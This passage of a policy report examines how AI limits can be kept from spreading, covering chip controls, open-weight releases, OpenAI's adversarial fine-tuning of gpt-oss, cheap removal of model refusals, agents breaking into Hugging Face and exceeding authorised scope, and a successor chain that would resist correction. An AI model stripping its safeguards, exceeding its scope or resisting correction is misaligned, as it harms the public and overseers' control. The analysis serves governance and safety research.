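Lowering the cap works for a few years at the slower rates. Inspectors can find a data centre with 32,000 chips, because it uses tens of megawatts of electricity, but 37 chips fit in a small room. A falling cap would also ban more and more ordinary work. At *g* = 6, it would rule out a training run the size of GPT-4's after about two years, and the companies that had agreed to the original cap might not accept that. A cap could also slow the improvement of algorithms, since researchers test new methods in large experiments, but researchers would still have the methods they had already developed.

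Lowering the cap also requires chips that accept a new limit after sale. Expiring licences would allow this, because the authority could include a lower limit at each renewal, but a limit fixed permanently in the circuits could not be changed. All of this is some way off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for verifying an international limit on training are not ready. If countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

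### Chips compared with weight security

Both approaches try to keep something away from people who would remove a limit, but they fail in different ways.

| | Guarding the weights | Controlling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly the developer's: isolated systems and slower research | Mostly lost sales for chipmakers and extra work for honest buyers |
| After a failure | The developer can't recall the file, and the thief can copy it without limit. | Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power and eventually becomes obsolete. |
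| Coverage | One developer's model, with any kind of limit | Anyone who needs many chips, including rivals who rebuild the system |
| Main gap | Rivals who train their own model | People who run a finished model on a few chips |
| Who must cooperate | The developer, its staff and its suppliers | Chipmakers, resellers, cloud companies and several governments |

Controlling chips is expensive, even though the location software is cheap. Nvidia has given up a business that brought in $2.4 billion in a single quarter. The controls also burden smaller companies. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

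A government can reverse a chip policy, as the changing rules on the H200 show. This lets it relax a control that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can also give way to lobbying. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong have roughly as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. One decision to let them through could therefore weaken the control about as much as years of smuggling. A developer can protect its weights without waiting for Washington or Beijing to change policy.

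## Releasing the weights to the public, and what a delay is worth

Guarding weights and controlling chips both reduce the number of people who can run a model without its limits. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that protection. Anyone can download the file, store it offline and pass it on, so nobody knows how many people have it. Nobody can work it out from download counts either, because one person may copy the file to a hundred machines and another may delete it the same day.

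The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a model if it finds a mistake. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers used it only on machines that Anthropic controlled. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model it has published, it can release a corrected version, but people can keep the old one, and those who want the dangerous ability have the least reason to update. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that the developer has no idea how people use the model, so it may not learn of the problem at all.

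Publishing the weights therefore makes two premises of the proliferation argument true or nearly true: others have the design, and at least one of the thousands of people who have it will almost certainly want to remove the limit. If the limit is easy to remove, a careful developer has to assume that someone will remove it, and find out before release what the model could do without it.

### Testing the model that an attacker could make

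OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of measuring how often an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests, because this tests only the version the developer releases. They altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker knows machine learning well and can spend at least a million dollars on compute, but can't afford to train an equivalent model from scratch.

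The researchers cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept the resulting models private.

To see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download, they compared the altered model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below High too.

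| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With gpt-oss before the changes | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better at best, within the margin of error |
| With o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Worse on every test |
| With open-weight models | Usually level with the best or better | Not compared |
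| With human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human comparison |

None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The altered model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, so more training in hacking did little to help. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, after which OpenAI released gpt-oss.

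The study is fairly good evidence that most attackers could not have made gpt-oss much more dangerous at the time, since OpenAI's researchers had better training tools than almost anyone else. But they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Their training data was small and left out many skills, and the programs that let the model use tools were simple. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. The researchers also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, which might have improved the model more than their own training did.

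They also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the hacking challenges meant for professionals. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery.

Filtering out half the training text on a subject may not limit a model much. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous documents and also cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not halved those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well in biology once both had stopped refusing. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a clear effect, but it removed nearly everything on its subject.

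The conclusion about gpt-oss does not apply to later open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which can sometimes write working attacks on browsers. Outsiders tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 2026, when people could already download both models, so they could warn defenders but could not inform the decision to release.

### Marginal risk

The comparison with other open-weight models was meant to measure marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what other available tools already allow. If *H* is the expected harm, then

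marginal risk = *H*<sub>with the release</sub> − *H*<sub>without it</sub>

Suppose criminals would succeed in 100 attacks a year with the tools they have, and in 103 if they also had the new model. The model's marginal risk is then three attacks a year, even if they used it in most of the 103. Wallace and colleagues emphasized this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights.

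The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which existing tools it is compared with. OpenAI can filter how people use o3 but not how they use downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so other open-weight models are a better baseline for gpt-oss than o3 is. Wallace and colleagues tested those models without the extra training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably overestimated its marginal risk.

The measure's weakness is that each developer can point to the previous release. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 5%, no single developer has added much, but the total has risen by 63%. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the harm a model could do regardless of what else is available. Otherwise, a series of small increases could make open-weight models dangerous without anyone having decided to allow it.

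### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, and reports followed that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the model's release as the trigger for an industry campaign to defend open weights. The campaign's main document is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. By August there were about 270, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

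Much of the letter is about economics. A hospital or a small company can adapt an open-weight model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Microsoft and the other signatories acknowledged that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards. They also warned that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a breach or failure of one could affect many people.

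The signatories supported the claim about safeguards by comparing released models to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and repair. The comparison works for flaws that a model's user wants to fix. A company will install a better version of a model to remove a weakness that lets strangers steal its data, but a criminal who uses a model to attack other people has no wish to add the safeguards that researchers have published.

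The claim about defenders has better evidence. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after a closed model's filters hindered its analysis of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Vetted access to a closed model without filters might also have worked, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was several months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The case is therefore a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but not for publishing the most capable ones immediately.

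Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models in general. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from universities and start-ups. The results would show whether a particular open model poses more risk than a closed one and whether its developer can reduce that risk.

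Amodei rejected two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, biology, a sufficiently capable model might quickly enable someone to turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's example was cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then repair it, so both sides could be right about the field they chose.

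Both sides have commercial interests. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Axios reports that critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed models from competition. Amodei's proposal would put Anthropic's own models through the same tests, which makes the accusation less convincing, although a large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

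David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected to the tests themselves. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he compared a testing agency to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that testing would cause long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China would not adopt the same rules. A government could shorten the queues by hiring more testers or exempting more models. The disadvantage is harder to remove, because an American test would not stop the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing its next Kimi model. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Without such an agreement, an American developer could hold back a model while people downloaded an equally capable Chinese one.

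CBS News reported in October on concerns that open-weight models are easier to manipulate than closed ones and can lack oversight. Anthropic noticed the customers whose work could support biological weapons because it ran Claude itself. If they had used a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer would not have seen their work.

But restricting open weights could also reduce oversight. Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unsupervised use. They may get models through informal channels or turn to providers outside Western regulation. He is particularly concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the kind of chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open-weight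 model on an ordinary server may be the only way to use AI without sending data abroad.

Gomes supports the claim about displacement mainly with evidence on related subjects. In one American case, smugglers evaded chip controls to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity, 69% suspected or knew that their staff used forbidden AI tools, but these were public tools, whose providers can usually see the requests. Neither example shows how many people would seek out an unsupervised model if developers stopped publishing their best weights. Some probably would, but many ordinary users would probably choose whatever was easiest.

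He also points out that closed models share some of the weaknesses of open ones. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect such requests, close the account or end the service, while a developer has no such control over published weights. Gomes would prefer to keep weights open and have chips verify and record how people train and run models, overseen by an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. These chips would have to become common first, and even then someone could run a finished model on a few old chips without these features.

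### How long a limit has to last

For many kinds of misuse, a limit can be useful if it holds until people have prepared for the capability, although much of this dispute assumes that a limit fails if anybody ever removes it. How long people have to prepare depends on how quickly the capability becomes cheaper.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives an early example. In 2020 the compute to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. That is a yearly factor *g* of about 3.2, near the lower end of the current estimates.

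Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) described two effects of such falling costs. More actors can afford to reach a given capability, but the leading developers benefit from the same improvements and have the most compute, so they tend to reach higher capabilities first. A dangerous ability is therefore likely to appear in a few well-funded laboratories before it becomes widely available. Those laboratories can warn others if they recognise the ability and are willing to disclose it.

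The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which responds to the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. She accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but argues that trying to prevent access indefinitely would fail and would threaten people's freedom.

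Toner's reason is that such a policy has to restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice disable a power grid, and the cost of that capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner still sees a use for chip controls aimed at the most advanced systems, which at any given time need enormous numbers of chips.

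She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a capability, for example by keeping their most advanced models private for months or years. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that defenders can start earlier. Companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and these trials could provide early warning.

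The buffer protects people only if they use the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides protective measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence reduces the immediate harm from it, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons company's staff into revealing passwords. Even if the criminal's AI has no safety limits, the company can make its staff's contact details hard to find (avoidance), train the staff to recognise such emails (defence), and store false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't trust what he steals (remedy).

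### Six months to prepare

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into a type of software that hospitals use. It limits the model, and anyone else needs six months to remove the limit or rebuild the ability. Meanwhile the developer warns the hospitals, which start to patch their systems (install corrected software). If *D* is the delay in months and *P* is the time needed to patch every system, some hospitals remain exposed for

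*E* = max(0, *P* − *D*)

If patching takes four months, every hospital is safe two months before the attackers are ready. If patching takes twelve months, some hospitals remain exposed for six months, but the delay still prevents much harm because many others will have finished before attacks begin.

The table assumes that hospitals patch at a steady rate and that attackers who have the ability do harm in proportion to the number of unpatched systems. Then, when *P* is longer than *D*, the remaining harm is (1 − *D*/*P*)<sup>2</sup> times what it would be without a delay.

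| Time to patch everything | Systems unpatched after six months | Harm compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | none |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% |
| 36 months | 83% | 69% |

The result depends on when the hospitals start. If they hear of the danger three months late, they finish the four-month job a month after the attackers are ready. If a good forecast lets them start six months before the model exists, they have a year, which is enough to finish even the twelve-month job. Forecasting can therefore help as much as delaying a release.

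A six-month delay is far too optimistic for most limits in published weights. The delay ends as soon as anyone takes the quickest route around the limit, and removing refusals takes hours or days. If the developer publishes the hospital model with refusals as its only limit, *D* is close to zero. Leaving out knowledge might delay a hobbyist by some weeks. To get a delay of several months, the developer would normally have to keep the weights private, and then *D* depends mostly on how soon rivals catch up, which currently takes about four months. With *D* = 4 and twelve months of patching, 44% of the harm would remain.

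Keeping the model private could also slow down defenders, which is the concern behind the letter from Microsoft and others. Suppose the hospitals' software suppliers can't find the flaws without the model, and need four months to patch everything once they have it. If the developer waits six months to release it, the hospitals are exposed for four months after the release, just as they would have been if it had come out at once, so the delay doesn't help them. If attackers already have a comparable model, the delay lengthens the hospitals' exposure from four months to ten. A developer can avoid most of this by giving vetted suppliers supervised access while withholding the weights from everyone else. Small suppliers need that access as well as large ones, because attackers can choose whichever system hasn't been patched.

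When one successful attack would be a catastrophe, the right measure is the chance of such an attack, not the average harm. In the twelve-month case, half the systems are still unpatched after a six-month delay, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% in each month after release that any system remains unpatched. The chance of one before patching is complete is then 11% without the delay and 6% with it, which may still be far too high.

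A short delay helps least when no defence will be developed. If the monthly risk stayed at 1% indefinitely, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 70% without the delay and 68% with it. The risk from biology could stay close to this case for a long time if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. Governments can still begin with measures that are quicker than a vaccine, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which Toner mentions.

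Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals with dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She is also pessimistic about misuse if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. New techniques could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and the buffer for that ability would then end before anyone noticed it had begun.

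## Why a developer would keep or drop the limit

A limit gives people time to prepare only while everyone who holds a copy of the AI is unable or unwilling to remove it. The fourth premise of the proliferation argument is that at least one holder will want the unlimited version. Criminals are the obvious example, but a respectable company may also want it if the limit makes its product worse than a competitor's.

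### Restricted systems in the market

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern examines one kind of limit, a restriction on acting. A tool AI only answers questions, while an agent AI acts on its own. Google Maps, the usual example of a tool, suggests routes and lets the driver decide. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that a general AI could work the same way and would be far safer than an agent. Gwern argues that such an AI would lose to agents for two reasons.

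The first reason to drop the limit is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of a task's time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole task at most 1/*h* times as fast. If *h* is 50%, the speed at most doubles. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost games because of their human members' mistakes.

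The second reason is that agents learn better. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. An AI that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a problem, learns more than one that receives a fixed set of examples. Gwern adds a short proof: an agent that takes no actions is a tool, so an agent can always match a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

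Developers have behaved much as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. Eric Drexler, whom Gwern lists as further reading, took the opposing view in 2019, arguing that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects that "the pressure will always be there".

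The proof applies to other limits too. Removing a limit takes no ability away from a model, but how much its owner gains depends on what customers want. A model that is slower, less intelligent or unable to act is worse at almost every job, while one that knows nothing about pathogens is still as good at bookkeeping or programming. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Filters on a service fall in between, because they sometimes block harmless work.

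### When dropping a limit pays

Suppose two developers sell similar models with the same limit and each earns a profit of 50. If only one drops the limit, it takes an amount *s* of the other's profit, because some customers prefer the unrestricted product. Dropping the limit costs a developer *k*, which covers the work of removing it, expected fines and damages, and lost reputation. The table compares a heavy limit, such as a ban on acting without approval, with a light one, such as missing knowledge of pathogens. In the table, *s* is 20 for the heavy limit and 1 for the light one, and *k* is 5 for both.

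| Developer A | Developer B | Heavy limit: profits of A and B | Light limit: profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Keeps it | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Drops it | Keeps it | 65 and 30 | 46 and 49 |
| Keeps it | Drops it | 30 and 65 | 49 and 46 |
| Drops it | Drops it | 45 and 45 | 45 and 45 |

With the heavy limit, A earns more by dropping it whatever B does. A earns 65 instead of 50 if B keeps the limit, and 45 instead of 30 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop the limit and earn 45, although each would have earned 50 if both had kept it. With the light limit, each earns more by keeping it whatever the other does. The better choice changes at *s* = *k*.

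The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, and that harm can make dropping the limit a bad choice for society even when it is profitable for the developer. The table is also based on a market of fixed size. If unrestricted models attract new customers, both developers may profit from dropping the limit, and an agreement between them becomes less likely.

A government can get developers to keep the heavy limit by raising *k* above 20. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 150, three times a developer's profit, to add the missing 15. Researchers can instead lower *s*, for example by making filters block harmless work less often.

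A limit that doesn't affect most users may still seriously hinder a few. Vaccine researchers, for example, need knowledge about pathogens, which developers can provide through vetted access. Someone planning a biological attack wants exactly the missing knowledge and doesn't care about market share, so the table doesn't apply to that person. Two different reasons therefore support the fourth premise. Ordinary companies under competitive pressure have reason to drop heavy limits, while light limits are mainly at risk from rare holders with unusual aims. A large enough group of holders will probably include at least one such holder.

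### What leading developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause is about as burdensome as a limit can be, because rivals may overtake a company that stops. Anthropic kept its filters on hacking and biology, which are much less of a burden. This fits the table, though one company's choices are weak evidence for a general rule.

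OpenAI's decision in September seems to suggest the opposite. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model is expensive. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another incident would probably have harmed it more than usual. Many customers would also avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a release for safety, at least when the danger also threatens the company.

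In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also published in September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that step. Musk, who runs a competing AI company, posted "Dario is right".

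These statements suggest that some leaders think they are in the situation in the heavy-limit column, where everyone would do better if all held back. But a company can safely admit evaluators on its own, because doing so gives rivals little advantage. Slowing down would give them more, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to do that without the others, while Musk's post made no commitments.

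The behaviour of a few leading developers is very weak evidence about unknown holders. Even if 45% of everyone who might hold the model would remove a limit, there would be a 5% chance that five holders picked at random would all keep it. Leading developers are also far from a random sample. They have customers, investors, famous names and regulators watching them, so *k* is much larger for them than for an anonymous person with a downloaded file. The thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face are better evidence about anonymous holders.

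### Duties on people who modify a model

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses how governments could respond when someone modifies another developer's model. They could place duties on the modifier, require the original developer to reduce the risk from modifications, or make no new rules but clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

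Williams and colleagues expect duties on original developers to be necessary. These companies are few and generally have the resources to comply, whereas modifiers range from individuals to large corporations worldwide. But an original developer can't predict every modification, and strict duties might lead it to forbid harmless ones. Williams and colleagues are therefore open to adding duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

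A developer with a duty to reduce the risk from modifications to an open-weight model would in practice have to make the model more resistant to tampering, test what an attacker could turn it into, or not publish the weights.

The European Union has chosen a narrow version of duties on modifiers. Its AI Act places obligations on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody else modifies a model. The European Commission (2025) tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. As an indication of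 such a change, the Commission uses a share of compute:

*C*<sub>modification</sub> > ⅓ *C*<sub>original training</sub>

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. The Commission made the main threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models.

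Removing a limit usually takes far less compute than this. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered model took about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so the one-third threshold is about 600 times higher. An attack that needed 20 times as many tokens would still be 30 times too small to count. (Their model was itself too small to meet the Commission's usual criterion for a general-purpose model, but the same shares would apply to a larger one.)

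The fixed threshold for a model with systemic risk is just as hard to reach. At $3 per chip-hour and 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, reaching it would cost a modifier about $7 million in compute, compared with about $200 for removing Llama 2's refusals. The method based on Arditi's research needs hardly any training, so a threshold in training compute would not cover it even if the Commission set the threshold much lower.

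The rule therefore mainly covers removals that are already difficult. Few people would have the resources to remove a limit if doing so took a third of the original compute, so such a limit would hardly need legal protection. The European Commission wrote the rule to decide who has to document a modified model, not to protect limits. Its *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

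A regulator might still be able to act even if removing the limit takes little compute. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and removing refusals from a very capable model plausibly changes its systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission intends to assess significant changes case by case. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

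Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they count jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial modifications. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied a more direct approach, comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after the change. The Centre acknowledges that it is hard to decide how much change makes a new model. But the difference should be easy to see when refusals are removed, because a model that used to refuse most dangerous requests now answers them.

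Lowering the compute threshold would work less well. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns with that needed for typical business and academic work, and concluded that thresholds low enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt that work. Some limits, such as a cap on how long a model works on a task, can also be removed without any training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none imposes duties for running a model. Regulators also depend on honest reporting, because none of the regimes reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer declares.

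The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and that the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new one about known limitations. This protects people affected by a company's hiring software, but someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to offer the model as a high-risk system.

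The guidelines may do more to protect limits through their effect on original developers. The Commission justifies duties on those who extensively modify a model by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller and more common changes, including the removal of refusals. The Commission also lets a developer seek an exemption from the rules on systemic risk by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, but not by pointing to safeguards such as training it to refuse.

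All these duties apply to anyone who supplies a model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Someone who removes a limit at home and keeps the result private is not a provider. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them. These discussions can work with a company that can be contacted and has a reputation to protect, but not with an anonymous uploader.

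### Platforms, licences and liability

Platforms that host modified models can reduce how many people use them. The Commission's guidelines place the provider's duties on whoever develops and uploads a model, not on the owner of the repository. Platforms therefore largely set their own rules for modified models, and Hugging Face has applied its own unevenly, as its treatment of GLM-5.3 showed.

A platform also faces a choice like the one in the payoff table. If it removes unrestricted models, their makers can move to a competitor. The platform would lose little from such a strict policy if these models brought in little money. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. With it, a platform could at least see which original model an upload came from and what its maker had changed.

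Developers could also restrict dangerous uses through their licences. Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let anyone modify the model and pass it on, but it may include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to the public. A developer can therefore forbid dangerous uses without losing open-source status, though it probably can't forbid people to remove the limit. The developer could sue a company that ignores the licence, but the licence won't stop a criminal.

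Liability raises *k* by making the person who removed the limit pay for the harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to compensate people harmed by its defects. They want the same modifications to trigger duties under the AI Act and liability under the directive. To find out who is responsible, an investigator could give the same prompt to the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the modification probably caused it.

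This could influence a company like Abliteration.ai, which sells access under its own name. It would have less effect on other holders. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a modified model for free may not be liable under it. A court also can't collect more than the defendant owns. If a company with $10 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, it can lose at most 1% of the damage, so it has too little reason to be careful.

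### Agreements between states

National rules don't govern what developers do in other countries. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which keep any AI in the world from being dangerous. They argue that a local solution that can't be applied globally will not affect the course of history, because many other AIs will appear without it. This is the most general form of the proliferation argument, though it overlooks the value of a delay. They add that an international agreement could turn a local solution into a global one.

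They are pessimistic about such agreements. They consider a ban on AI unfeasible under current conditions and think it would probably help only bad actors. They imagine a United Nations agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect laboratories and in return give members access to one another's results. To work, it would have to act much faster and more forcefully than the nuclear agency, and they see little support for that unless a spectacular accident happens first. Governments would give up little by joining an agreement to keep one light limit, such as leaving pathogen data out of openly released models, and much less than they would under a ban.

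States would also have to believe one another. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Several of the difficulties with such an assurance would also affect a promise to keep a limit.

The promise may not hold if the balance of power later changes. A government that breaks its word normally loses reputation and trade, but these losses may seem minor to a state that has gained an overwhelming advantage. In the payoff table, *s* could grow enormously while *k* shrinks. Intentions can also change when new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. A state that plans to break its promise also has every reason to make the same sacrifices as an honest one to appear sincere. Patell and Guest think it is more promising to place assets in escrow, where a state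 would lose them if it broke its word and recover them if it kept it. But even a large deposit might be too small compared with what the state could gain by cheating.

Verification is another difficulty. Rivals would need to know that the AI systems they have been told about are limited, and that there are no secret ones. It is hard to prove that the known systems are limited without revealing how they work. Since anyone with the weights can cheaply undo a model's refusals, a state would have to prove both that a model had the limit and that nobody had changed it since. Checking for secret systems might require using chip-based verification to track large amounts of computing power throughout the country.

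### Limits and the systems that come next

Even a perfectly verified limit applies only to the system that has it. AI systems already help people develop their successors, and Patell and Guest ask whether a limited system might help build an unlimited one. A model without any knowledge of virology can still write the training program for a model that will learn virology. Something similar has already happened between companies: SenseTime used Claude to write software for its distillation project.

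Patell and Guest suggest a possible remedy in which each system would help build the next only if the next had the same guarantee, including the readiness to refuse to help build a successor without it. Each step would have to be extremely reliable. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on the guarantee, the chance that it survives ten generations is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%.

They doubt that anyone can yet build such a chain, because developers can't reliably control the behaviour of even one system. The chain could also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct a mistake, and a system that protects its guarantee against every change would resist that correction. Whoever chose the guarantee could also make bad or malicious principles permanent.

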